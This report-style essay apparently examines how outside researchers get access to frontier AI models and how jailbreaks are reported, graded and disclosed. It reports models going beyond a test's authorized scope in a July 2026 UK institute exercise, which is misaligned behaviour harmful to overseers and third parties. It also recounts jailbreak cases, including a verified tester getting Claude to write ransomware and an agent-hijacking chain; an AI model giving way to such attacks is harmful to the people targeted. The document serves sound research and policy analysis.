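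OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March 2026, takes reports from anyone but excludes jailbreaks. It rewards findings such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI handles jailbreaks that yield dangerous biological information in private campaigns. It excludes jailbreaks from the public program because people find minor ones constantly, and the reports would overwhelm it. But this means a student who discovers a serious jailbreak has to hope for an invitation to a private campaign.

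Anthropic's newer channel, a HackerOne program, is more open. Security researchers can use it to submit cyber jailbreaks they discover in Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic offers to all users. The announcement doesn't specify whether researchers are authorized to search for jailbreaks or only to report them. Anthropic's ban on unauthorized jailbreaking might still apply to the search, so a careful researcher would read the program's terms before starting. A jailbreak that only produces answers about pathogens would be outside the program's scope.

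### Government testers and the EU code

Government testers get much more access than bounty participants. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguard systems, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. The institute used these between May and August 2025 to test protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system and to Claude at several stages of development.

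Testers with this much access can tell whether the model or a classifier stopped an attack, while a bounty participant usually has to guess. Early access also helps them understand how a product's parts work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied ChatGPT Agent before its release and attacked it afterward. The center found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought that OpenAI's protections made these flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time.

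Tests run by vetted researchers can still be unsafe. In July 2026 the UK institute switched off the cyber classifiers on several models to measure their underlying abilities, and gave the models live internet access. It told them to break into three connected simulated environments and named several systems that were off limits. OpenAI says the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The institute had permission for the experiment, but neither it nor the companies had agreed to these actions.

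OpenAI describes its agreements with both governments' testers as voluntary. Outside testing depends somewhat less on a company's goodwill in the European Union. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

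The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for outside evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

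After release, signatories are supposed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who respect certain limits, which gives those they admit a form of safe harbor.

On paper, this gives outside researchers their strongest claim to access anywhere, but no particular researcher can insist on it, because the company writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. For example, a company could comply by admitting three professional firms and no universities.

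The duties also apply mainly to publicly released models. OpenAI's governance framework, which covers the EU rules and a California law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. However, since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of some models before release. For GPT-5, these included tests for deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

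### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months and see systems that outside testers usually don't. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of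 the model's architecture. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behavior, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
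| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
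| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks and hopes to return for about eight more in early 2027. Even six weeks is long by recent standards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

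The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so readers will have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

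Several AI safety researchers say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

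OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Some of the critics have reasons to be hostile. Mother Jones's parent organization has sued OpenAI, and three of the harshest critics are safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. But OpenAI's own documents support their main point. In a footnote that thezvi quotes, the company concedes that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. The access is deep in places, but METR can study only one training run and talk only to approved staff, restrictions that would be unusual for an employee.

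The four assessors also do a different kind of research from the student's. They mostly study whether OpenAI's models misbehave by themselves, or whether the company would notice if they did. None is mainly tasked with testing whether a stranger could jailbreak the public service. The closest work is METR's stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, which the two organizations have done once and preliminarily agreed to repeat on a broader scale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling these assessments a first phase, so later ones might include jailbreaks.

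### OpenAI's trusted access levels

The hospital's analyst wants a model's safeguards relaxed so that she can test something other than the safeguards themselves. It is hard for the provider to distinguish her from a criminal, who would send many of the same requests and could tell the same story. Covert tests of four chatbots, reported in the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support the view that a user's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also ask who applicants are and where they work.

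OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access that OpenAI had in May 2026. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration but declines to attack a live address. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead with the attack. OpenAI said that the Cyber version was mainly trained to refuse less and was not meant to be much more capable.

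OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak, and it has two levels above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved organizations, though OpenAI says some individuals may get access as an exception.

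Blue approval helps individual researchers less than its description suggests. It reduces refusals on models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. It does the same on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only for users whose organization also has Red approval, and it has no effect on GPT-6.2. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore still gets the standard refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Even with Red approval, an organization needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

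OpenAI reviews the risks and each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion favors people who already have some standing in the field. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. After OpenAI approves an organization, an administrator still has to turn on access for particular people or projects.

Users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. They can't pass the access on to customers or build it into a product. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests. Anyone who needs it has to negotiate it separately. Some safeguards can apply even at the Red level. The May version blocked verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems, among other things.

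### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| Level | Who may apply | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of offensive tools and exploits |
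| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

Individual applicants need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. They also describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Organizations applying for Defense Access must give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to some basic account security measures.

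A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, as long as it is in the firm's own name. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and show a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months. Every organization at this level also has to attest that it runs background checks, controls outgoing network traffic and uses devices it manages itself. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

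If the hospital's analyst is on its staff, the hospital has to apply, with proof of its own security program and evidence of her team's skill. If she is a freelancer, the hospital can't cover her under its own approval, because Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Her firm would then need a further approval to work for clients. She could get Defense Access as an individual, but that doesn't cover penetration testing.

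Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program, except organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and uses the data to look for misuse. This is reasonable for a program that gives people access to dangerous tools, but unpublished vulnerabilities that a researcher finds may be stored on Anthropic's servers, which some clients' contracts would presumably forbid.

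At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. Neither Anthropic's program documentation nor OpenAI's describes routinely checking each target with its owner. Both companies seem to rely on the researcher's word, backed by monitoring and the threat of removal.

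### What Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension, it explained how the model's classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Class | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
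| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, studying for certifications | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The line between high and low risk depends partly on what competitors' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that many available models can already find, so that defenders can fix them, but it wants a request blocked if only Fable could find the vulnerability. A request could therefore move from high risk to low risk just because another company released a better model.

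Classifiers make mistakes near any cutoff, so Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of low-risk and even benign requests, which it calls the safety margin, to let fewer high-risk requests through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Fable's classifiers can't distinguish authorized penetration tests from unauthorized ones, so Anthropic sends professionals to other models. Its verification program covers the Mythos line and recent Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. A verified researcher therefore gets Mythos, with cyber safeguards that match her level in the program, rather than a version of Fable with looser safeguards.

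Mythos 5 came before this arrangement, which begins with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had earlier reserved Mythos models for organizations it selected, such as the members of Project Glasswing, its effort to secure critical software. It then made a considerable change by opening Mythos to applicants, including individuals. Someone with Defense Access and an ordinary subscription can now use Mythos for defensive work, whereas OpenAI does not reduce refusals for individuals on its newest models.

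### Why verification doesn't permit jailbreaks

A researcher with Red Team Access may use Claude to break into a network she is authorized to test, but she still may not jailbreak Claude. Anthropic says that the program adjusts only its cyber safeguards, leaving protections in areas such as biology in place, and that its usage policy, including the ban on unauthorized jailbreaks, applies in full. OpenAI's usage policies also still apply to Daybreak users.

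A verified account would be poorly suited to studying safeguards anyway. If the student got Defense Access and Claude analyzed malware for her, she would learn nothing about what it does for the public, because Anthropic would have relaxed the safeguard she wanted to measure. She needs an ordinary account with a technical safe harbor.

A bounty invitation lets a researcher attack a company's biological safeguards, but if her jailbreak also made the model willing to hack, she would have no right to use the model to attack someone's website.

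### Blocked work and missing applicants

Anthropic itself says that wide safety margins block legitimate work, which is good evidence that they do. Some of that work is ordinary, such as reverse engineering of malware, which Anthropic lists as benign and Fable's classifiers aren't intended to block. Yet an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis. Verification reduces the problem, but Anthropic still tells approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

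Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the margin is justified, because that would require knowing what share of honest requests the classifiers block and what share of dangerous ones a narrower margin would let through.

One security tester's experience suggests that access controls can block harmless requests and still allow prohibited ones. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. A classifier blocked the request. He applied to the verification program and was accepted a few days later, after vetting that he thought "wasn't exactly robust". He was admitted on the understanding that he still couldn't do things like write ransomware, but he then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write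 it.

This case involved one person in April 2026, before Anthropic introduced the three levels and their stricter requirements. But it's a reason not to judge a program by how hard it is to enter, because a demanding application does little good if the safeguards that are supposed to remain in place don't work.

There is less evidence about who these programs exclude. Early-career researchers without a public record have an obvious reason to complain, but documented complaints from them are hard to find, and neither company reports in its program documentation how many applicants it rejects. The argument that these researchers are excluded therefore has to rely on the entry requirements.

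Those requirements are light for the lowest tier. A student with a passport and a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic doesn't ask individuals for publications or certifications. If it turns her down, she can reapply after seven days.

The requirements are much harder to meet when the work is offensive. A university counts as an organization, so a university lab could apply for Red Team Access. It would have to name its testing team and show evidence such as a security certificate for the university or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It would also need certified members, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted report of an internal test. An established group could probably manage this, but a new one would find it difficult to build the record it needs to qualify, at least with these models.

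Some organizations can't qualify however good their record is. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over its access, so a university laboratory might fail to qualify because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

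Exclusion harms researchers least when they have a substitute. If the student wants an AI system's help in finding software flaws, she can download GLM-5.3, a somewhat less capable model, without applying to anyone. But she can't use a downloaded model to test whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers can stop her. For that work she depends on bounties, which mostly invite people who have already found a jailbreak.

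## Who may be told about a successful attack?

If a student gets a jailbreak to work on a hosted model, she has to decide whom to tell. The company hosting the model can't do anything about the jailbreak until it knows. Other companies may have the same weakness, and governments and users may want to hear about it too. But anyone who learns how the jailbreak works can use it.

Security researchers deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes it. The vendor writes a patch while she keeps the details to herself for an agreed period, usually a few months at most. Then she publishes, and users learn why they should install the patch. If the vendor has done nothing by the deadline, she can publish anyway, so the vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring her.

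A flaw that affects many vendors needs a coordinator. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories afterward. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC can give a flaw an identifier so that companies and users can check whether they are affected. The work can be slow. In 2021, hackers exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products. Few companies document the free code they use, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected software.

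Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish findings about ordinary flaws in its own computer systems and asks them to coordinate the timing. On HackerOne, it adds that they are free to report similar flaws to other services. Its rules for biological jailbreaks are much stricter.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each company has to fix its own, whereas one patch for Log4j worked for everyone who installed it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher therefore has to notify every company herself.

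Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

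Jailbreak fixes are also less complete than software fixes. A software patch usually removes the faulty code, while a company that learns of a jailbreak may only train a classifier to recognize it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier the company trained after one such report blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It isn't obvious when a jailbreak counts as fixed, so it isn't obvious when the researcher may publish.

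Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave dispute this in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions are probably partly right. A company may be able to block a known technique quickly even if it cannot fix the general weakness, and an embargo only needs to last until that technique is blocked.

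Fixes to an open-weight model don't reach copies already downloaded. Attackers can train the refusals out of their own copies, so keeping a jailbreak secret mainly protects the companies that run the model for customers or build products on it. Those companies can add classifiers if someone warns them before publication, but a researcher may not know which companies they are. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through retrained versions and shared components.

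The evidence of an attack can also be dangerous. To prove that a jailbreak produces advice on weapons, a researcher has to show the company at least some of the advice. For sexual images of children, even possessing or submitting the proof may be a crime. Few of the 12 systems gave people reporting attacks any guidance about this.

### Nondisclosure terms

The nondisclosure agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties are much stricter than the terms of Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

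| | Anthropic's biological bounty | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted participants | Accepted participants | Anyone |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Required | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent | The agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Allowed once the researcher has coordinated the timing |
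| Telling other affected companies | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |
| Pays for reports | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's confidentiality agreement covers jailbreaks in its bounty program, "even resolved ones". Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but after that it mostly protects the company's reputation, at least if the researcher leaves the model's harmful answers out of any disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that such agreements can keep a finding from governments and other developers indefinitely.

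Confidentiality rules can also hold back a researcher's career. Anthropic asks some applicants to its program for vetted cyber testers to show public evidence of their skill, and they can't cite a jailbreak they are never allowed to mention.

The companies also decide how much to pay for a report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and at the company's discretion. A researcher who disagrees with the company's assessment can't show the jailbreak to an outside expert without permission.

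Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline over a reported cyber jailbreak, and it needed to show that it had a credible process. A better reason to treat cyber and biology differently is that software makers can patch a flaw that becomes public, while there is no comparable fix for a published method of making a pathogen. Biologists have long disputed which dangerous findings to publish. The risk justifies keeping the answers secret, but not forbidding a participant to say, a year later, that she got past the classifiers and that Anthropic fixed the problem.

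Researchers outside these programs often have nowhere to report an attack. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's suggested alternative, the feedback button in its chatbot, but could not describe a method of attack there and got no confirmation that anyone had received the complaint. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

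### Why companies prefer secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that a working jailbreak can do harm until the company blocks it. If the student posted hers on social media, people looking for weapons advice could use it the same afternoon. This supports only a temporary embargo.

Companies also like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that legal liability also plays a part. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's own records of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. If so, a company might be safer leaving an email unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later walked back its support. None of this shows that a company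 ignored a particular report for legal reasons, and having too few staff to answer reports would explain xAI's silence just as well.

Secrecy also has risks. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market. Others may publish jailbreaks for attention or to force a quick fix. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, most commenters on the programming forum Hacker News were critical, and one said the work matched his interests but the nondisclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many skilled people stay away from such programs, but a company that relies on volunteers should probably want to know.

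### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make several changes immediately. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and any other company with the same weakness. Companies would accept reports all year, publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. They would also share data on jailbreaks with one another, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

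In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would handle jailbreaks as CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. A researcher would prove her identity and submit her jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help her publish and pay her from a fund the companies contribute to. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

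The statistics might be the most valuable part, because outsiders know little about how quickly companies respond. They are also a reason for companies to refuse to join. The clearinghouse would also be difficult to secure, since it would hold working jailbreaks for many models before anyone had fixed them.

FLARE-AI, a free online tool released on July 1, 2026, avoids some of that danger by not storing reports. It came out of consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including the major AI companies. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) had already called for companies to invest in this kind of infrastructure.

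A person using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs her to the authorities and won't accept the report. Otherwise, she sees only the questions relevant to her case. Six answers are required, and a detailed report can include up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organizations' software can read and suggests who should receive it. She can choose among the suggestions or download the report and send it herself, without giving her name.

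A successful attack could be reported through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC staff would review the report and, if they thought it was warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something close to this, and they call FLARE-AI a first step toward it.

FLARE-AI is an early step. The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that only a few organizations were receiving reports so far. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool also can't make a company respond. xAI could have ignored Barton-Cooper's report just as easily if it had come through FLARE-AI, though CERT/CC would have had a copy if he had chosen to send one.

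The US government also has a clearinghouse, but for software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He directed the Treasury and the security agencies, working with companies that volunteered, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and decide which patches should come first.

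The Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched on July 14, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. The White House announcement (2026) describes the program as a way to receive and patch software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention jailbreaks. The Treasury manages it, and according to CyberScoop, it accepts outside reports through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon.

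If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a web server, the flaw belongs in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but the jailbreak has no obvious place there. Anthropic has promised to take part in Gold Eagle and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The Carnegie Mellon connection might eventually bring the two kinds of report together.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Executive Order 14409 also set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber capability to qualify. The order's section on testing expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict a model already on sale.

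Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which gives selected partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a colleague's seat on Amazon's board, describes the result more ominously as information about how to conduct a cyberattack.

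On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. It could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it shut the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

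Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's commentary on the case, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, says the likely reasoning was that if people could jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive cyber tools, the wrong people could use it against the country.

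Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, that the vulnerabilities shown were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

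Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, went further and denied that there had been a jailbreak. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, she argued that defenders should be able to ask a model to find bugs, fix them and write tests for the patch. She and more than 100 other security leaders asked the government to reverse the restrictions.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained the new classifier. Fable returned 19 days after the shutdown, on July 1. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

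Anthropic published its fullest defense on the day the controls ended. It had tested other models and found that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If this is right, attackers could have had the same capabilities during the shutdown by downloading an open-weight model.

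But many of the claims that matter most come from Anthropic alone.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Anthropic and a US official |
| The government had provided only verbal evidence by June 12 | Anthropic only |
| The technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos models | Anthropic only |
| Kimi K2.7 and other models reproduced the findings | Anthropic only |
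| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic only |
| US government testers consider Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, reporting the testers' view |

The claim about Kimi K2.7 is the most important, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe how it prompted the other models or how many attempts they needed. A flaw is easier to find if someone points to the right code. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, while its later account added the exploit code. This may not change the conclusion, since Anthropic says even its weaker models could write that code, but it shows why an independent check would have helped.

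An embargo like those in software would have given Anthropic time to respond before anyone acted. Anthropic did not say in either of its posts when Amazon reported the technique, or whether Anthropic or the government heard first. A company that has seen a report lead to a worldwide shutdown within days of launch may be reluctant to accept Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to let researchers notify governments. Anthropic has nevertheless promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to submit its new safeguards for testing.

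### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
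- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill he needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he can get hold of the technique.

Grading starts with capability gain. If it is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the level.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
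| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if the company has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell flaw. Suppose that in December 2021 someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool or model can. The attacker gains something he couldn't get elsewhere, so the graders go on to the other axes. If the jailbreak works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth. The graders could still raise its final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

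Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell. The output is the same as in the earlier case, but scanners already detect the flaw, so the attacker gains no capability. Grading stops there, and the jailbreak is a CJS-0.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also get a zero, since weaker models could do the same things. That score is convenient for Anthropic, but the principle behind it is reasonable and would help a company decide which reports to deal with first.

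The score depends on how thoroughly the graders test a technique. A technique that found only minor flaws in a first demonstration might find worse ones with more effort, so the graders need to try it on harder targets before they give it a zero.

The discoverability axis also takes secrecy into account, giving the highest score to a jailbreak that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. If the student signs a nondisclosure agreement, her jailbreak may get a lower rating than if she had posted it online. The lower rating is a fair estimate of immediate danger, but a company could use it to justify a slower fix. Other people might find the same jailbreak in the meantime and tell nobody.

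0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing scale, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. Anthropic's draft does not score this, because it measures breadth by tasks and targets. If a jailbreak worked on ten companies' models, a grader might even conclude that each model added little to what an attacker could get from the other nine. A clearinghouse that notifies companies would need to know how many models a technique affects, whatever severity score it used.

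### When open models catch up

Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the tools an attacker already has, so the release of a capable open-weight model can lower the score of a jailbreak on a hosted model. If open models stay about half a year behind hosted ones, a jailbreak's score could fall to zero within months, even if the company never fixes the jailbreak.

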